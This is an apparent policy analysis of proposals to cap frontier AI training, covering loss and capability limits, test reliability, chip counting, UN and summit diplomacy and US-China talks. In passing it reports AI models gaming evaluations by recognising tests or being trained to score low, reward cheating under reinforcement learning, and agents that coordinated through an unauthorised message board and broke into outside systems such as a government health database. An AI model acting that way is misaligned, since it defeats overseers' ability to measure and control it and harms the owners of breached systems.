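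The acceleration may not last. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as the loss fell. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Whatever the explanation, a given fall in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability, so nobody can be sure what a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

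Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' loss per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. The one that splits it into 130 tokens averages 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 200 averages 0.52 and looks much better. Davidmanheim raised this objection about OpenAI and Anthropic. Scoring per character on a shared text would largely solve the problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could easily prepare such a text.

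### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
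| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high, and customers don't care about the figure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle with a company that changed its training objective and had a plausible reason. Kaplan argues that a capability score is harder to depress because a developer has to either sell a worse product or lie. This argument is persuasive for a company with customers, but not for a military laboratory, which has none.

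Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. A badly designed task can reward cheating, and intensive training then reinforces the cheating. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the ones with stronger pre-training misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

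Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none if an outside body judged compliance. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stopped companies from using them in pre-training. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

### How a capability limit could work

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model. Developers would track its overall capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up their research, and how involved humans remain. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models. To give them time, developers would have to wait before using a new model for capabilities research.

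The capability score relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers, as the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In the theory's usual form,

expected score on a test = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model is expected to get half marks when C equals D. Once a test becomes too easy, evaluators can add harder ones without starting a new scale.

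Suppose developers had agreed on a limit of 180 on Anthropic's version. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, according to 机器之心, and would have been under the limit. Anthropic's unreleased September model scored 181.8, so the company would have had to meet the agreed safety conditions before using it. The November model, at 186.3, would have been well over the limit. Anthropic could have anticipated this from the loss, which helps predict a model's strength before the later stages of training begin.

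OpenAI went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want these limits even for well-behaved AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

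A capability limit addresses the danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but it is hard to express as a number. The units of a capability index depend on its statistical model and choice of tests, so a ten-point gain does not show how much smarter than people a model is. Today's systems are also far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so an average could hide the one ability that matters. Once models can solve problems that no human can, examiners will have no human results to compare them with.

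### Test results as treaty evidence

A capability limit is only as reliable as the tests used to enforce it, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has warned that such tests are not on track to do what governments expect of them. Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who let it try 200 times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. An owner with enough chips to run it 10,000 times can expect about ten successes.

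Prompts, tools and further training can also bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model extra training to uncover abilities its developer has hidden. Rival states would find this hard to accept because it requires deep access to the model.

A model that recognises a test may hold back or behave unusually well. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, so the tests may become less reliable as models become more dangerous. Epoch AI warns that its scores can overestimate the capabilities of a model trained for the tests. Under a capability limit, a developer could instead train a model to score low.

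Even an accurate score for a finished model comes late, because the owner could already have copied the model by then. Testing saved versions during training would help, but reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's abilities in the final stages. A national regulator can manage these problems by demanding retests and prosecuting companies that lie. Under an agreement between the United States and China, however, a low score would show only that the inspectors had not found a breach.

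### What counting chips can still establish

If inspectors know how many chips a country has, they can calculate the most computation those chips could have done, whatever the owner claims. They cannot calculate a comparable limit for an algorithm or a test score. Kaplan himself says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

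backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification, and another forum user replied that hidden projects would now be easier than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov answered in the same discussion that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the latest methods.

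If he is right, a secret site with 5,000 H100s would need nearly eight months at the speeds in MIRI's treaty. Scher and Thiergart think this is about the largest site a state could probably hide. With a sixfold gain each year, the site would need 39 days a year later and less than a week the year after that. Counting chips would therefore help against today's most capable models for perhaps only a year or two, unless governments also slowed the spread of better methods.

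A rule could combine compute and capability measures, using each where it works best. Inspectors would count chips to limit what undeclared sites could do, and evaluators would test the models at declared sites. A run above a modest compute threshold would trigger testing, and so would a high capability score from a smaller run. McCandlish favours a similar approach in domestic law, where regulators would consider a model's abilities and the pace of AI-run research as well as the size of a single run.

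Another approach is to limit the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. This would cover small experiments and reinforcement learning, which a cap on single pre-training runs misses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, and that independent auditors verify the published totals. Their example company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

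The audits would have to separate capabilities research from safety research that uses the same models and chips. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

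## AI summits and the United Nations

Auditors could check a limit that companies accept or one government imposes, but a limit on rival states needs an agreement between them. Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks of advanced AI at four summits and several times at the United Nations. They have often asked developers to test their models and disclose more about them, but none of their joint statements sets a limit on training.

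### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories wanted developers to test their models for safety and to be open about how they plan to handle dangerous abilities.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a training run. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had crossed them.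 It had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in that judgement.

In a separate statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration based on voluntary measures.

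| Government statement | Closest it came to a limit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety testing by developers | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing on thresholds | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on safety | Signed | Signed |

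The two powers have both signed only the texts that ask governments to set no thresholds.

### The UN board's brief on verification

In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board addressed verification, a subject the summits had left out, in a six-page brief. The brief defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". This definition covers much more than treaties. A verifier might confirm how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and with what results, how people are using the finished model, or how much computing power the developer has. Ideally, the verifier would learn this without seeing any trade secrets.

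The board does not think all of these claims are equally easy to check. Even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are not good enough. The board thinks verifiers could check some other things now or soon:

- how much compute a developer has, and how it divides that compute between training and running models
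- where the chips are, at least roughly
- where the training data came from
- whether the developer followed its declared procedures for safety testing

The board seems optimistic about verifying training data, since existing tests still struggle to detect data that a developer has not declared. This matters less for a cap on training, which depends mostly on the amount and use of compute.

The board lists four ways to collect evidence: human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware that reports on its own use, and whistleblower protection. Because sophisticated checks inside chips are still years away, the board would begin with tamper-resistant records and developers' own reports. It warns that these reports cannot replace outside checks.

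Its most concrete suggestion is the system mentioned earlier, in which cloud companies check that a developer has registered a large training run with its own government or an international body. The board considers this technically feasible and leaves aside the political obstacles.

The board acknowledges that developers could get around the system by renting chips in other countries. It proposes no threshold, but if developers had to give notice of any run above 10^25 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 2.4 × 10^25 could divide it equally among three cloud companies in three countries. Each company would see a job of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and have no reason to ask for a notice, so someone would have to combine their records to discover the whole run. Cloud companies also cannot refuse access to a developer that uses its own data centres.

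The board says the system could lead to licences, but it does not propose a cap. A proposed treaty for a global compute cap appears only in a footnote, among works on the dangers of an AI arms race.

For checks between rival states, the board discusses much the same tools as the Oxford and RAND reports, including confidential computing and neutral data centres. It adds that governments may resist revealing even the location or size of their data centres.

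The agreement between these documents does not independently confirm that the proposals would work, because people who worked on the proposals also contributed to the brief. Baker, Harack, Trager and Scher, who worked on the RAND, Oxford and MIRI proposals, took part in the expert discussion behind it, and Dalrymple, who worked on FlexHEG, reviewed it. The brief does show that their ideas had reached the UN.

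The brief does not commit any government. It carries a disclaimer that the board's views are not necessarily those of the United Nations, and a separate disclaimer covers its recommendations. Member states did not negotiate the text and have no duty to respond to it.

### The red lines deadline

Three months later, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. They also wanted strong means of enforcement.

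The organisers' examples of red lines included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Counting chips would do little to enforce either ban, because inspectors would have to examine military command systems for the first and test models for the second. A government could therefore accept every red line on such a list without limiting the size of training runs.

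As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the signatories asked for. On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging the Security Council to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

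Guterres wants governments to work through two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are meant to give every country the same evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can discuss how to respond.

Neither body can impose a limit. The General Assembly told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it. It also restricted both bodies to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the military data centres that rival governments would find hardest to inspect. The Dialogue's agreed topics include safe AI, transparency and human oversight, but not the verification of training runs.

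The panel can still help governments agree on the facts of an incident. If they disagree about what happened, they are unlikely to agree on a rule to prevent the next one. In September 2026 the panel published an account of the Hugging Face incident, including how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board (*From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026).

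In his November speech, Guterres asked for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" and for a shared system of risk management with independent oversight. This would mean testing models and checking developers' precautions. A government could support this without accepting a limit on developers' compute.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea led another on 24 September 2025. The meeting that France called for 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

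Incidents that summer made the meeting urgent. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached third parties' systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

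Four people briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined by video link. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) is the source for most of their requests below.

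| Speaker | Testing, disclosure and verification | Restrictions on AI or its use |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats | No building of systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe |
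| Amodei | Common tests; notification of serious incidents; ways for states to assess models and verify commitments | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | None reported |

Bengio came closest to asking for a slowdown. He told the Council that the companies blame a race they have chosen to run: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also answered the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, noting that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Stanciuc's report credits him with the call for licences. These would restrict training only if developers needed one before starting a run, not just before releasing the model.

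Altman's condition would require a company without the evidence to stop building, but he addressed it to companies and it doesn't specify who would judge the evidence. He wanted common standards and better information from governments.

Amodei spoke eleven days after publishing his essay on pacing. He asked for the kind of verification system that a training limit would need, but did not propose a limit. The commitments he had in mind could be much narrower, such as the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. To verify that ban, inspectors would have to look at how people use models, including small ones, and would learn little from measuring training compute.

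Delangue was more worried about power concentrating in a few companies and countries than about powerful AI itself. He warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions and wanted wider use of open-source AI. He told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). His example is a fair warning that badly designed safeguards can hamper defenders, but open models also make a training limit harder to enforce.

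### How governments answered

The United States rejected a pause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners. At the Council's 2025 meeting, he had said that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

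Kratsios did not reject all talks, but he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That leaves room for direct deals, such as the narrow one on AI incidents that the United States and China made around Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that week, but very little for an international inspectorate.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026). He also argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology.

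This was much friendlier to the UN than the American position. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But the press accounts don't suggest that Fu proposed a cap on training or offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China would have to do both before anyone could tell whether its support for oversight extends to a verified limit. China and the United States can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

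France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to the atom and said the international community must now regulate it. France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it spreads knowledge that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, agreed that the Council should act before a disaster, but warned against regulating too much or too little.

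British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that the company leaders were saying "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. He said Britain would seek a single set of global standards to make AI development safe when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly that these standards should secure "transparency and access", according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), which quoted his speech in Danish.

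The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Neither had joined the 21 countries that called for stronger international oversight of frontier AI that same week, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). But a British plan would still need American support, and Kratsios had just opposed new global structures. Washington may find transparency and access easier to accept than a limit on training, and both would help a verifier.

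Britain has not yet published the details. In reply to a question in Parliament about which aspects of AI security the government would put first, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on 27 November that it would announce its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

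## Talks between the United States and China

The United States rejects new global structures, so any limit on both leading AI powers would probably have to start as a deal between them. Since 2024 the two countries have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. No official text from these talks appears to mention a limit on training or a way to verify one.

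### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

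In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one rule, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

Donald Trump took up the subject when he visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to a new round of AI talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is a good reason to talk, but it would also make inspections hard to negotiate, since each government would expect the other's inspectors to look for the same information.

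The two governments also described the Beijing summit differently. Both said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. Diplomats can accept that ambiguity, but a cap on training would need a much more exact text because inspectors would have to apply it.

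| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold new talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Officials, before the Washington summit | First AI dialogue of the Trump administration |
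| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

### The Washington summit

The September dialogue took place the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

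The leaders approved the idea during the visit of 23 to 25 September. The Chinese record, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists AI as the seventh of eight items. The three-sentence item sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", schedules the next exchange for November, and announces a communication channel for AI incidents.

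The American version is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages side by side, and they match almost word for word. The main difference is the forum's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese record uses the name "AI Dialogue" and never mentions super intelligence.

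The American name could easily mislead readers, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that his order to federal agencies left existing legal definitions unchanged. The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments have started negotiating about the systems that MIRI's treaty would forbid.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

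These gaps could matter in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent that mistake, but only if an official in Washington already knew that such an event had to be reported and an official in Beijing had some reason to believe the explanation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

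The US government might not know about the incident in time, either. A government can't warn another about an incident until it learns of it, and no general federal law yet requires American AI companies to report such events, although the FRONTIER Act would. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics database in June 2026, about three months before the prime minister revealed it.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may be just as important for AI, since a serious incident could well involve military computers.

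### Shenzhen and the missing session

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject.

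It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and neither appears to have reported a separate session since. They may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue. If so, it took place between two presidents who also had trade, tariffs and oil shipments to discuss, rather than in a working session of experts in testing models.

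Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" with China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish some. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a specific definition. No published text appears to set out what the guardrails are. They could be anything from a promise to test models to a ban on certain uses, and there is no sign that they include a cap on training.

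Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the rule from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

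The difference between "any" and "major" is large. A drone that picks its own target in an operation a general has approved would break the first version of the rule but might well satisfy the third. All three versions cover more than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting a weapon reveals too much about it, so none of the versions would be easy to verify. The rule also does not limit training runs, since a country could keep a human in charge of every weapon it owns and still train a model of any size.

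### What an alert reveals, and what a limit would

An incident channel requires much less of a government than a verified limit does. In the power-company example, Washington would have to admit that something had gone wrong. It might also share the internet addresses the agents used, so that Chinese engineers could block them. It could keep secret how the model was trained, what else the model can do, and where the chips are.

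| | Incident channel | Verified cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| What a government reveals | An event, and enough detail to limit the damage | How many chips it has, where they are, and evidence of what they computed |
| Who chooses what to reveal | The government sending the alert | The agreement, with inspectors checking the answers |
| What it takes to run | A secure line and staff on duty | Chip registers, site visits and recording equipment |
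| What the other side learns if nothing is reported | Very little | That inspectors looked and found no breach |

The last row is the most important. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that an American company is secretly exceeding an agreed cap. A year without a message on the incident channel should leave their estimate at 10%, because a cheating company would not report itself. But if inspectors with a 90% chance of catching such a breach find nothing, their estimate should fall to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1.1%.

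Governments also have reasons not to send alerts. An alert about an unreleased model would show a rival that the model exists and roughly what it can do. If the alert leaked, it could also show other attackers that a target was vulnerable. Governments will therefore be most tempted to withhold alerts about the incidents that reveal most about their best AI.

The Cold War offers some evidence that agreements on emergency communication can lead to limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel has a similar purpose. The two countries agreed to their first treaty limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 and their first treaty with intrusive on-site inspections in 1987.

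The hotline did not necessarily cause the later treaties, and the process took 24 years. Much of the progress also depended on satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos in 1972, so neither had to let inspectors in. Satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so an AI cap would need intrusive checks from the start.

A channel could still help, because the two governments would have to settle on some common terms and measures to agree on what counts as a reportable incident, and their staff would learn whom to call. The channel could later carry advance notice of large training runs, which Scher and colleagues suggest as one of the gradual steps toward a cap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other notice of long-range missile launches. The comparison is limited because an unannounced training run, unlike an unannounced launch, might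 not show up on the other side's sensors.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. He warned that distrust could hold back even that. A direct line between the two governments could also go unanswered, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

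### The American position

Trump usually describes AI as a contest. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September 2026 (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). At the Washington summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His officials were discussing guardrails with China at about the same time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

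By November his tone had softened, at least towards China, and his phrase "joint guardrails" suggests that he does not oppose all restraint. But his administration's policy has changed less than his language. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the race for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

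Those two statements are compatible if guardrails cover only how people use AI. They would conflict if the guardrails included a cap on training, because a cap that stopped both countries would make the leader give up more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has also ruled out what he calls "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. That objection might not apply to a cap that the United States and China enforced between themselves. But such a cap would still require Chinese inspectors, or equipment that China trusted, in American data centres, which no American official appears to have offered.

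### The Chinese position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about restraint. At the White House, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

However, human control is a broad aim, and a government can support it without limiting training. Xi's phrase could justify a cap on training, since nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but it could equally justify more safety research or tighter Communist Party control of AI.

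Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published stronger language in a November 2026 essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

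Observers disagree about how much the essay reveals of the leadership's thinking. Qiushi publishes Xi's speeches, but also articles by scholars and commentators, which carry much less weight. The safest conclusion is that the party allows, and perhaps wants, its members to discuss the danger. There would be stronger evidence of the leadership's views if Xi used the same language himself or Chinese officials proposed a specific limit in the dialogue, but neither appears to have happened.

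China's most consistent demand is for an end to American restrictions on its technology. Its officials raised the subject in Geneva in 2024, and it has come up around almost every meeting since. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators predicted before the September talks that Washington would tighten its controls further and that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Washington did tighten them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

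The second half of the prediction may also be coming true. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks China is many years behind.

Export controls give China a reason to resist the checks on a cap, but not the cap itself. A common cap would constrain the United States more, because it currently has more chips. But to check compliance, verifiers would need a register of every advanced chip in China, including smuggled ones and those made in Chinese factories. American officials could also use the register to find smugglers and decide which Chinese factories to target next. China would therefore have good reason to want some relief from the controls before handing over the register, while the United States would want the register first.

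### Talks among scientists

Scientists from the two countries have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West, who take part in a personal capacity. Their conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group first met in England in October 2023.

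At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants called on governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

Verification became a central subject at the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. The meeting's statement made three main proposals. States would prepare together for AI emergencies. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before going beyond agreed thresholds. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund independent research on safety and verification, and this funding would grow to a significant share of global spending on AI research.

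The Venice signatories wanted verification methods that protect secrets. At first, a government would use them to check a developer's test results and safeguards. Later, states might use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The Oxford and RAND reports took up this problem the following year. The signatories expected the methods to combine outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips, and wanted international teams to develop the methods and try to break them.

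In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and called for red lines that states could verify. The signatories did not need permission from either government. This independence lets participants in such talks agree on a sensible research programme in a few days, but it also means they cannot open data centres to inspectors.

Brookings and Tsinghua have held a less prominent dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have compiled a glossary in English and Chinese. A shared vocabulary would be a useful place to start, because the official channel still has no public definition of an "incident".

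The official dialogue could adopt the Venice research programme without committing either side to a cap. For example, American and Chinese engineers could each try to fool a recording device of the kind Cankaya and colleagues designed, using a small cluster of older chips that holds no secrets. Export rules and security laws might complicate even this test. But it would produce evidence about whether the two countries could check each other's training runs at all, which three summits in 2026 did not produce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

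## Why no government has adopted a verified limit

Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a cap on training, so the two have not disagreed over how to inspect one. Researchers attribute the lack of a cap to competition, secrecy, the difficulty of ending such an agreement, the money at stake, and disagreement about the danger. These explanations overlap, but some fit the history of arms control better than others.

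### Two rivals and a cap

The most common explanation is that a country that stops alone will lose to one that does not. Suppose states A and B can each keep to a cap or race ahead. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, with A's first:

| | B keeps the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

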